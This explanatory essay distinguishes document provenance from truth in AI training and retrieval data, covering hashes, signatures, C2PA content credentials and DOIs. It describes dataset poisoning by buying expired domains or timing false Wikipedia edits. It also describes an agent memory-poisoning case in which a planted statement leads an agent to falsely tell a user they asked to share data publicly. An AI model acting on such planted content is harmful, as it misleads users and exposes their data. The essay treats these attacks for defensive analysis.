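# Provenance and Veracity in the Data That AI Systems Learn From and Retrieve

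## Background: where a document came from and whether it is true

The provenance of a document is the record of where it came from, who has held it and what they changed. Its veracity is whether its claims are true. The two are different properties, since a letter that really came from the person who signed it can be entirely wrong and an unsigned note can be right.

The difference matters for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models depend on documents that other people wrote. Developers train a model on trillions of words, and many systems also look up documents when a user asks a question. Nobody can check all of this text by hand, so developers rely on signs that a program can detect, such as a web address, a digital signature, a citation or a polished style. Most of these signs concern where a document came from or how it is written,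 and do not directly show whether it is true.

### How text reaches a model

Text can reach a model in training or at the moment of a question.

Training usually starts from a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. In late 2023 it held around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, with three to five billion more added each month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

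Developers then cut this material down. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its developers took Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 and extracted the main text, leaving out menus and page code. They blocked the addresses of known malicious sites, kept only pages that a classifier identified with high confidence as English or Chinese, and screened for repetitive text and sensitive content. They then removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares short numerical fingerprints of pages instead of the pages themselves. Two specially adapted language models graded the remaining documents, and the developers kept only those rated "high-quality". Other developers' choices differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, says that existing Common Crawl pipelines share largely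 the same core design.

Albalak and colleagues describe each of these steps using the same two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep the document, for example by keeping every document that scores above 0.9. When developers use such a number to decide what enters a training set, it is a quality score. The number might record whether the text is longer than ten tokens, or how likely the text is to be a Wikipedia article. Neither measures truth, and the survey describes "high-quality" as an ambiguous target.

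After filtering, developers mix the data by deciding how many times each document will appear. Filtering can only keep or remove a document, while mixing can also repeat it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose developers published all of its training data. They drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. One of their methods was quality-aware upsampling, which repeats documents that score well, so a high-scoring document can appear several times in the mix.

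Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) a little with each batch of text, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This process does not keep the documents in any retrievable form. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that a model's weights do not link back to its training data by default. Even if developers knew where a page came from, the model cannot access that information unless they wrote it into the text, for instance by putting the web domain at the top. Outsiders can trace a model's output back to its likely sources only when developers publish the data, as the Olmo team did.

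The other route is through a retrieval system. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a query, searches an index or the live web, ranks the passages it finds and places the best ones in the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on that input. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish the routes by their effect on the model's weights, which change with training data but not with input given at the time of a question. An operator can delete a false page from an index so that the next answer doesn't draw on it, but the page's influence is much harder to remove once it has shaped the weights.

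That line is less sharp now that some AI agents keep memory between sessions. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes agents that condense what they read into notes and later retrieve the notes without the original. A claim from a web page can then outlast the page in the agent's memory, even though the model's weights never changed.

A document's origin is easier to preserve in retrieval than in training, because each retrieved passage comes with an address. But knowing the origin does not guarantee that the answer is sound, or even that it is based on the passages it cites. *ProvenAI* (2026) separates three checks: whether the data flowing into an answer was authentic and unmanipulated, whether the data that shaped the answer is the data the system claims to have used, and whether the answer is correct. An attacker who cannot corrupt a document or forge a signature may still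 be able to influence which documents the system retrieves. Uncited passages can also bias the answer.

### Five terms

Hohensinner and colleagues adopt a definition of data provenance as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". Under this definition, many documents have no provenance, because nobody recorded their origin or the record was lost. A provenance record can also be wrong. Their survey leaves out data quality, on the ground that the subject deserves its own survey.

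A document is authentic if it is what it purports to be. A statement attributed to the health ministry, for example, is authentic if the ministry issued it. Integrity is a narrower property. A document has integrity if it has not been altered since a given moment, and the term means little unless that moment is specified. A document with integrity may still be inauthentic, because it may have been forged before that moment.

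Veracity is primarily a property of individual claims rather than whole documents. If a long article makes 200 claims and 190 are true, labeling the whole article "true" or "false" loses most of that information.

Source reliability is the share of a source's claims, on a given kind of question, that are true. If a checker samples 1,000 statements by a railway company about departure times and finds 950 of them correct, the company's reliability on departure times is about 0.95. That figure is little help in judging the company's statements about its own finances. Veracity concerns a single claim, so the figure also cannot establish whether the company's statement that the 10:15 will leave on time today is true.

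He and Yu put the gap between these properties into logical notation. For a stored item *v* that carries the proposition φ(*v*), they write

Authenticated(*v*) ⇏ True(φ(*v*)),

which means that proof of who issued a statement does not imply that the statement is true. They add that a claim can meet every rule of evidence that a system imposes and be false, and that a claim without support can be true. A cryptographic signature, in their words, guarantees "message integrity, not informant veracity".

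### Archivists, historians and courts

Archivists had to decide what a document could prove long before computers. Luciana Duranti's 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* sets out the two ideas they use. A record is reliable when it can stand for the fact it is about. For example, an official can treat the bearer of a reliable certificate of citizenship as a citizen. Reliability depends on how people made the record: whether its form is complete, with a date and a signature, and how strictly rules governed its creation. A record is authentic when it is the document it is presented as, which depends on what happened to it after it was made. A glossary that the Society of American Archivists used until 2020 quotes the same contrast, tying reliability to a document's creation and authenticity to its transmission and custody.

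Duranti's reliability describes how a single record was made, so unlike source reliability, it involves no count of true and false claims. Her main conclusion, that proof of authenticity cannot make a record more reliable than it was when it was created, still carries over. If a manager writes a hasty email outside any set procedure, an electronic seal and a time stamp will make it an authentic record, but a reader should still verify what it says. In Roman towns, by contrast, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and the copies could be more reliable than the originals because they were made under a stricter procedure.

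Archivists presume that a record's content is truthful if the record is both reliable and authentic. Duranti worried that keepers of electronic records were working only on authenticity, adopting seals and time stamps while people created records more carelessly than ever. She warned that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use".

Historians draw a similar distinction. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1906), a classic manual, has one section on external criticism and another on internal criticism. External criticism establishes when, where and by whom a source was written, what earlier material its author used and whether the text has survived intact. Internal criticism examines the content, and the manual devotes a chapter to the good faith and accuracy of authors. An honest witness can still be inaccurate, for example because they stood too far away to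 see. Historians do not reject a text merely because it is anonymous, and they tend to weigh a source statement by statement. An author's general trustworthiness gives each statement a starting probability, which evidence about that statement can raise or lower.

American courts apply the distinction under formal rules. Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011), on authentication, requires a party who offers an item to produce enough evidence for a finding that it is "what the proponent claims it is". According to the drafters' note, meeting this requirement "by no means assures admission", because other rules, such as the one against hearsay, may still exclude the item. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust it because the opposing side cannot cross-examine the person who made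 it.

Newspapers show how the two rules interact. Rule 902 accepts a printed newspaper as authentic without further proof, because people rarely forge one. But if a party offers a newspaper's report to prove that a lorry ran a red light, a judge may still exclude the report as hearsay. In old drafting minutes on the U.S. Courts website, the drafters' reporter says that an authenticated document is not necessarily admissible.

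In practice, the line between authenticity and truth is less clear than the note suggests. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, discusses a California murder trial in which prosecutors offered photographs of handguns from the defendant's phone. The defence objected that nobody had shown the guns to be real, let alone that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeals court held that the prosecution had authenticated the pictures as "gun photos found on defendant's phone" and had to show nothing more. Johnson defends this approach, which requires a party to show only that an item is what the party claims it is. He finds, however, that most courts also require proof of whatever facts make the item relevant, so a party who offers a photograph from social media must generally show that it depicts its subject accurately. The test of authenticity in those courts therefore includes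 part of the question of truth.

One clause of Rule 901 itself confuses authenticity with reliability. It lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", which is a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the clause, examines nineteen federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 and finds the same confusion in several. One opinion relied on an earlier appellate discussion under which a party who offers an image from Google Earth must establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy, which is far harder than showing that the image is a screenshot from Google Earth.

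When the committee that drafts these rules turned to AI, it again treated the two problems separately. Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes one draft rule to address the reliability of machine-generated conclusions that a party offers without an expert, and another to address the authenticity of possible deepfakes. Under the deepfake draft, a party who alleges fabrication must first present evidence of it. The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, a stricter standard than courts normally apply. Neither draft is in force. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed action on the first and promised more study of both. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as moving towards shelving the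 project.

### Four documents

A document may or may not be authentic, and may or may not be true, which makes four combinations. The table gives an example of each and shows what happens if a reader checks only the document's origin.

| Document | Authentic? | Content true? | Outcome of checking origin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizenship certificate from the competent office, for a person who is a citizen | Yes | Yes | The reader accepts a true document |
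| A weather station's signed log, from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high | Yes | No | The reader accepts a false document |
| A fabricated recording of a crime that never took place | No | No | The reader rejects a false document |
| A forged charter that replaces a burnt original and records a grant the king did make | No | Yes | The reader rejects a true document |

The right person signed the thermometer log in good faith and nobody altered it, but every temperature in it is wrong. Someone has to compare the thermometer with another one to find the error, because examining the signature cannot reveal it.

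*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent case similar to that of the fabricated recording. A confidential informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce a federal indictment in Texas. The government later had the case dismissed, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. Checking where the material came from would have been the right test here, and nothing in the public record indicates that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

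A reader who discovers that the charter is forged loses a reason to believe in the grant, but the forgery does not prove that the grant was never made. An anonymous leaflet that correctly gives the boiling point of water is not a forgery, because it claims no author. It lacks provenance, so a reader who checks its origin finds no answer.

Checking a document's origin gives the right result in the first and third rows of the table and the wrong result in the other two. If forgers mostly forge to deceive, and competent offices mostly get their facts right, the first and third rows will be far more common than the others, and the check will be right much more than half the time. How common they are depends on the source and the subject, and has to be measured.

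### Two hard cases

A company might announce in a press release that its new battery has passed all safety tests when the battery has failed them. If the release is on the company's own website, carries a valid signature and has not changed since publication, its provenance is complete, but this establishes only that the company made the claim on that date. For some purposes, that is all the document needs to show. An investor suing for fraud would want the release as evidence because the suit is about the false statement itself. Hearsay law makes a similar distinction. The investor offers the release to show what the company said, but the company would face a hearsay objection if it offered the release to prove that the battery passed.

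A faulty thermometer gets every reading wrong, but a company that lies about its battery may be accurate about its address, directors and opening hours. A single reliability score for all the company's statements would then be high, and it would mislead readers about the battery, the one subject on which the company has a motive to deceive.

Veracity is even harder to record when a source accurately quotes a false claim. For example, a newspaper may correctly report that a minister said a bridge was safe when it was not. The newspaper's claim is true but the minister's is false, so anyone who records the article's veracity has to specify which claim they mean. If somebody later summarises the article and drops the words "the minister said", the summary presents the false claim as fact.

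He and Yu design their system to address this kind of loss. They give every stored item a type, which separates attributed reports (someone said that something happened) from observed events (the system recorded it happening). An authenticated message can support an attributed report but never an observed event. In their example of what goes wrong without these types, an agent reads an untrusted document containing a planted statement that the user likes to share data publicly. A background process condenses this into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

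They tested the design on 24 cases they wrote by hand, 19 of which could have led to the release of an unsafe statement. Their typed system released none of the 19 unqualified, while a simpler rule that checked only source tags released 18. The test did not use a language model, so it shows that the rules work as intended but not how well they would work on ordinary text. It also illustrates that recording where a claim came from may achieve little without recording what kind of claim that source supports.

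Quotation can also make one source look like several. If ten outlets repeat the minister's assurance, a retrieval system may find ten pages that agree, which He and Yu call false corroboration. Under their definition, two items are independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised original source and they share no original sources. All ten pages trace back to the minister, so they count as one source. Removing duplicates from training data solves only part of this problem, because fingerprints of the wording catch copies but miss thorough paraphrases.

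Some researchers would nevertheless set the question of truth aside. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), which surveys experts on AI-generated disinformation, considers determining truth computationally intractable and proposes verifying provenance instead. Its respondents repeatedly said that they did not want AI to be the arbiter of truth and would prefer tools that show where an item came from. The proposal has much in its favor, because a program can verify a signature without understanding the text, while no program can check every claim on the web. But it would not resolve the cases of the press release and the thermometer log, and so would leave the imbalance that Duranti warned archivists about. Even if every document in a training set had perfect provenance, the set could still contain every mistake and lie that its authors had written.

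Three questions follow for AI systems. The first is what can be proved by each available signal, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file), a content credential (a signed record of who made a file and how they edited it) or a journal article's identifier. The second is where the people who build datasets and retrieval systems have treated evidence of origin, or of good writing, as evidence of truth. The third is whether this leads models to treat false claims as true, and to keep doing so when a question approaches the matter indirectly.

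## What hashes, signatures and content credentials prove

A digital signature covers the hash of a file, and a content credential is a signed set of statements that includes such a hash. A successful check of a hash, signature or credential proves one specific claim about the file. People often take it to prove more, so the exact claim is worth writing out each time.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. C2PA (2026), the technical specification for content credentials, permits three such functions. One of them, SHA-256, gives these digests for two nearly identical sentences:

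| Text | First 16 characters of the digest |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

The second sentence adds only a full stop, which is enough to change all 16 characters. The digest changes just as completely whether an edit leaves the meaning intact, as this one does, or could kill someone, as a changed digit in a medical leaflet could. MinHash, the method for finding near-duplicates, instead gives similar pages similar fingerprints.

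A matching digest proves that a file has the same bytes as the file from which someone computed the stored digest. It therefore establishes the file's integrity only from the time of that computation. It does not show who wrote the file or who computed the digest. If the digest is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other, so a careful user gets the digest from somewhere else.

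Hashes matter for training data because some large datasets link to their content instead of storing it, and that content can change. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of web addresses with captions, and developers download the images themselves. Its compilers filtered the list according to what they found at each address, but a developer who downloads the images a year later may get different ones.

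Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could exploit the delay between compiling a list of image URLs and downloading the images. Some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and choose what later downloaders would receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. Even if the compilers had filtered their images well, later downloaders would be training on different ones.

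Compilers can prevent this by storing a digest beside each address. The downloader then hashes every file and discards any that does not match. But harmless changes also break the match. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that re-encoding or recompressing an image invalidates its hash even when the picture looks the same. A new advertisement on a web page would also change the page's hash. A strict check therefore discards some good files, and a mismatch alone does not show that anyone attacked the dataset.

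Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that stored digests do not stop. Some datasets include periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken goes into the dataset even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Every later copy that matches the snapshot's digest will contain the false edit. The same is true of an honest mistake already on the page. A digest can detect changes made after it was computed, but someone still has to check whether the text was true at that point.

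### Signatures

A digital signature adds a link to whoever approved the file. The signer generates two related numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to give out. To sign a file, the signer's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. A reader's software hashes the copy it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the resulting digest. The test fails if the file has changed or if the signature came from a different key. There is no practical way to produce a valid signature from the public key alone.

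At this point the reader knows only that the holder of some key signed the file. In a certificate, an organisation called a certificate authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a named party, such as a newspaper or a camera maker. The reader's software accepts the statement if it trusts that authority or another one that vouches for it. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check that they have reached the right bank. PDF files have used such certificates since 2000, according to C2PA (2025), a paper in which the standard's technical group answers its critics.

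A successful signature check against a certificate proves that someone able to use the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. That signer may not be the party named in the certificate. The check also succeeds if a thief signed with a copied key, an employee signed without permission, or a faulty device signed a file it should have refused.

Certificate authorities revoke the certificate of a compromised key, but this helps only if the reader's software checks for revocations. Certificates also expire. To keep a signature usable after that, the signer can add a time-stamp from a trusted outside service, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. C2PA's technical group warns that a credential without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a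 signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of tampering until the cause of the failure is known.

If none of this goes wrong, a signature on the battery company's press release would make it much harder for the company to deny issuing the release, but the release would still be false.

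### What a content credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the standard for content credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it draws on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft. Google, Meta and Amazon also take part. The current specification is version 2.4, from April 2026, but the description and quotations here come from version 2.3, from January 2026.

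The technical name for a content credential is a manifest. As an example, the specification describes how a camera creates a manifest for a photograph. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera's model and where the user took the picture. Two kinds of assertion are required. One lists actions, such as the camera creating the file. The other is the "hard binding", which ties the manifest to the file using one or more hashes of the file. The camera then lists all the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with its private key and embeds the whole manifest in the image file.

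If somebody later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient", so a file can accumulate a history. The history may have gaps, because people also use programs that do not update it. C2PA's technical group accepts this and says that a file with missing history can still be trusted based on who signed the latest manifest.

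A validator program checks the manifest and can give it one of three grades. A *well-formed* manifest follows the rules of the format. A *valid* one also has a matching signature, made with a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be revoked. A *trusted* one is valid, and its signer's certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list, normally the one C2PA maintains. The grades matter because anyone can issue themselves a certificate and use it to make a valid manifest.

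The sentence that a trusted credential proves is longer than the others: *someone able to use a key that a listed authority certified made these statements about this file, and nobody has since changed the statements or the parts of the file that the hash covers.*

A valid content credential does not prove that its statements are true. The C2PA specification repeats a guiding principle that it "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The technical group's 2025 paper uses the word "true" where the specification has "good" or "bad". A diagram of the trust model places the consumer outside it and leaves them to decide whether the assertions are true. C2PA's technical documents have been clear about this limit, but Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by its advocates have sometimes promised more.

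Inconsistent use of the word "authenticity" adds to the confusion. The specification defines it as a set of facts that a program can verify as free from tampering, which is close to what archivists would call integrity. Golaszewski and colleagues use it for whether content "truthfully represents real-world events", which is veracity. A buyer who reads that a product "verifies authenticity" could reasonably take it to mean either.

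### Labels for AI-made content

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) gives guidance on labelling AI-made material. Its main tool is a field that records the type of source behind each action on a file. The field's values come from a vocabulary that the news industry's technical body maintains.

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model made the whole file | A picture generated from a written prompt |
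| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model altered or enhanced existing material | A photograph from which AI removed a tree |
| compositeSynthetic | A composite with at least one AI-made element | A street scene with an AI-made car in it |
| humanEdits | A person made the change | A designer's retouching of an AI-made picture |

According to the guidance, a credential for a file made partly by AI can mark the rectangle of an image that AI altered, the paragraphs of a PDF that AI wrote, or the seconds of a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face. It can also include the prompt, the model's name and the degree of human involvement, and point to hashes of the model's training dataset. Those hashes would help an outsider establish which files were used to train the model that made a picture, but they would be equally valid for a dataset full of errors.

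None of these values indicates whether the content is accurate. An AI-made diagram of the water cycle can be correct, and a person can retouch a photograph to deceive. A developer might have good reasons to use the labels to keep AI-made material out of a training set, but that would filter the data by origin rather than accuracy.

The labels also depend on signers applying them. To test what happens when a signer does not, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model and hid a watermark in each, a signal in the pixels that a detector can read but people cannot see. They then attached credentials that recorded an ordinary edit and left out the AI origin. The credentials passed the signature check and the watermark detector identified the same images as AI-made, but neither check used the other's result. When the team compared the two results for each image, they classified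 all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped versions.

They had issued the signing certificate to themselves, so under the specification these credentials would count as valid but not trusted. That weakens the demonstration somewhat, but the problem remains because the trust list checks who signed, and a listed signer can also leave something out. The proposed remedy works only on images that carry a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which just 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

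### Three cases in which nothing is forged

Suppose an activist hires actors, covers them in fake blood and photographs them as the victims of an attack. The camera works properly, nobody edits the picture and its credential receives the top grade. Every statement in the credential may be true, including the time and place, even though the attack never happened.

A more secure camera would not change this. The best current example is Apple's Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature announced in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. When the user turns the feature on, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone processes it, and a security chip signs details such as the zoom. The owner can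 later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that as well. Gregory, who helped shape C2PA's work on potential harms and whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers it the most reliable approach to capture so far.

Apple promises that users will be able to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Taken literally, this is accurate, because the signature can prove what the sensor recorded. It cannot prove that the scene wasn't staged or that the camera wasn't pointed at a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographs of existing images or screens, which are a common way to deceive such apps.

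The signer's identity also matters. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on how far the consumer trusts the signer. If a news agency signs a picture, readers can consider its record. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, which protects photographers who would be in danger if the picture identified them, but it also means readers can't use the signature to judge the photographer's honesty. How much a signature should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often such signers are right.

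A real photograph can have a false caption, as when someone posts a picture of a 2019 flood as a picture of this morning's flood. The caption is outside the image file, so the hash does not cover it and the signature remains valid. Putting the caption in the credential would prove only that the signer made the claim.

Credentials can still help here. If the photograph kept its credential, a reader could open it and see a signature from 2019, which would be enough to refute the post. This is an advantage over an unsigned picture, since old pictures with new captions are a familiar kind of misinformation. But the check only works for claims about time and place, and only when those details are secure. It would not expose a caption that gives the correct time and place of a street fight but names the wrong side as the attacker.

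The third case, still the most common, is a file without any credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that credentials are voluntary and that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. A genuine photograph can lose its credential when a friend forwards it. The absence of a credential therefore shows very little. The design of Google Messages, which began displaying credentials in September 2026, is consistent with this. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that the app shows the history attached to a file, shows nothing for files without one, and does not tell users whether a picture is real or fake.

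As credentials become common, people may wrongly treat a file without one as suspicious. Young and colleagues urge the industry to prevent legitimate media from being discredited in this way. They also describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes genuine material look synthetic. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) describes how, once fakes are everywhere, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake.

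The third case covers nearly all the training material for language models, because most of it is text. Young and colleagues say that C2PA's secure metadata works for text only in limited situations, such as in Office documents and PDFs. The specification allows a manifest to be stored separately when a file, such as a plain text file, cannot hold one. But developers who extract a page's main text for training would strip out an embedded manifest, and the extracted text would no longer match the hash in a separate one.

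### When the credential itself is wrong

In the three cases above, the credential was either correct or missing. A credential can also pass the check even though the origin it records for the file is false. This is a failure of authenticity, and engineers can do something about it.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera attach C2PA credentials to images, and on 4 September it confirmed a fault. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that the camera could be made to sign images it had not taken. He later obtained a valid signature for an AI-made picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued up to then, including those of photographers who had used the feature honestly. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email,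 in which Nikon warned that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports the same.

Revocation was less effective than it should have been. PetaPixel reported that the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates unless the user changed the settings. When Golaszewski and colleagues examined the Nikon case in 2026, one tool from Adobe still reported the signature on an AI image as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate. They date the revocation to November 2025, but their April 2026 paper also says that more than six months had passed since the revocation. The September date in the press reports fits that interval better.

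A second failure, affecting Android phones, became public in August 2026. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that a C2PA validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. This happened even though the app holds the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme currently defines. YouTube also labelled one of Buchanan's videos "captured with a camera" when it was not, and Google seems to have removed the label afterwards. Buchanan argues that the weakness cannot realistically be fixed on existing devices.

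Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They found problems that do not depend on any one camera. An attacker could replace the time-stamp on a credential without detection. The Pixel 10 Pro put location data in a part of the file that the hash skips, so someone could insert a false location without invalidating the signature. Both weaknesses matter for the flood photograph, where the date and place could expose the false caption. The team also found that different validators could give opposite verdicts on the same image.

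A more favourable 2025 paper by C2PA's technical group recommends that signers record the status of their certificates, and presents the certification programme as assurance that products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. They say version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for now in high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence.

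Most of these faults can be fixed, at least in principle. Validators can check for revoked certificates by default, a new version of the standard can bind the time-stamp to the signature, and phone makers can build more secure hardware. These fixes would not expose the staged attack, because even a perfectly secure camera would produce a trusted photograph of the actors in fake blood.

### Should AI decisions require authenticated images?

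Ibrahim (2026) argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that any AI system making consequential decisions from images should use authenticated ones. Ibrahim is chief communications officer of Truepic, which sells image authentication, so the proposal would create demand for the company's products, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

It begins by noting that AI systems now influence decisions ranging from insurance claims to drone strikes, and that many of these rest on visual evidence. As evidence that fraud is already common, Ibrahim cites a report by Verisk, a data company, in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident that they could detect deepfakes. (The first figure counts insurers who have encountered the problem at all, so it doesn't measure how many claims are fraudulent.)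 Ibrahim doubts that better detection will be enough, because criminals can choose AI models that leave no marker in their output, and simple edits, such as changing a date, need no AI and are hard for AI to detect. If nobody can reliably identify the fakes, the alternative is to ask for proof that a picture is genuine.

This reasoning is sound for an insurer whose customers photograph their damaged cars. The insurer can require them to take the picture in its own app, which signs the image at capture. A customer can then no longer simply submit an AI-generated picture of a dent or a photo of somebody else's car from the web. The insurer also avoids the problem of missing credentials, because it controls the whole process from the camera to the decision. Ferrara, who doesn't sell such a product, similarly writes that high-stakes decisions need "auditable provenance signals and process-level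 safeguards".

The second half of Ferrara's phrase covers what authentication leaves out. Ibrahim wants decisions to be "grounded in reality", and a signed photograph of a dent does prove that light from a dent reached the camera. But the customer claims that another driver caused the dent last Tuesday. The dent may be years old, or the customer may have made it with a hammer. Someone still has to compare the picture with the repair history or the police report, or go and look at the car. In a drone strike, a signed image could prove that a lorry was on the road, but the decision depends on what was inside it. Ibrahim concedes that authentication is "not a silver bullet", but the essay does not discuss authentic pictures that mislead.

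Ibrahim asks only for a rule that rejects every picture without authentication, not one that accepts every picture with it. The first rule harms honest people whose phones do not support the standard or whose pictures lost their credentials on the way. The harm may be small for an insurance claim, because the customer can usually take another photograph. It would be severe for evidence of a war crime, where the only picture may be one that a witness took years ago on a cheap phone. The second rule is more dangerous, and an automated system could easily end up following it by skipping other checks whenever a picture passes this one. That rule would also give criminals more reason to look for faults like those in the Nikon camera and the Pixel app.

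An organisation that controls how people take and submit pictures has good reason to require authentication, provided that its software checks for revoked certificates, people without a suitable device can submit evidence another way, and a separate process tests the claim the picture is meant to support. This reasoning does not extend to pictures collected from the open web, where most files have no credential to check. It applies even less to the articles and web pages from which language models learn. For scholarly articles, the usual sign of origin is a DOI, a registered identifier that involves no signature from the author.

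## What a DOI proves, and what happens with retracted and invented research

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is the string of numbers and letters that many journals print on the first page of an article. It proves less than a digital signature does, but it is a tempting signal for sorting documents automatically because readers often take it as a mark of serious research and a program can find it easily.

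### How a DOI works

Every DOI has a prefix and a suffix. In 10.20944/preprints202404.1687.v1, the prefix 10.20944 belongs to a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) run by the publisher MDPI. The server chose the suffix. The non-profit DOI Foundation governs the system and authorises the registration agencies that give out prefixes. These agencies include Crossref, which mainly serves publishers of journals, books and preprints, and DataCite, which mainly serves repositories of research data.

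To register a DOI, the publisher sends its registration agency the DOI, the object's current web address and metadata such as the title, authors, date and type of object. When a reader follows a DOI link, a central service looks up the address and forwards the reader to it. If the publisher moves its website, old citations keep working only if somebody sends the agency the new address.

An organisation normally has to join an agency before it can register DOIs, but an individual can get one through a platform that has joined. Anyone with a free account can upload a dataset or a report to Zenodo, a repository at the physics laboratory CERN, and get a DOI for it. Film and television companies have their own agency, so a sitcom episode can have a DOI too.

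The agencies check that the metadata follows the required format. They do not review the research or require that anyone else has reviewed it. A valid DOI proves that an organisation with a registered prefix recorded an object under that string, with a given description and address. The record does not have to include a hash of the file, so a publisher can replace the file without changing the DOI.

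The DOI in the example belongs to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an invented eye disease, credited to invented authors. According to its record, the server received the paper on 15 April 2024, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day.

### How journals record a retraction

When a journal retracts an article, it withdraws its support but normally leaves the DOI in place, because citations of the article would otherwise lead nowhere. In March 2026 the journal *Bioengineered* retracted a 2022 paper on an eye cancer over concerns about its data. The notice, *Statement of Retraction* (2026), has its own DOI and also gives the article's DOI. The article stays online with a "Retracted" watermark on each page.

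Publishers are also supposed to send Crossref metadata that links the notice to the article, so that a program looking up the article's DOI can find the retraction. Some don't. Retraction Watch, a blog that reports on retractions, compiles its own database of them, which Crossref bought in 2023 and made public.

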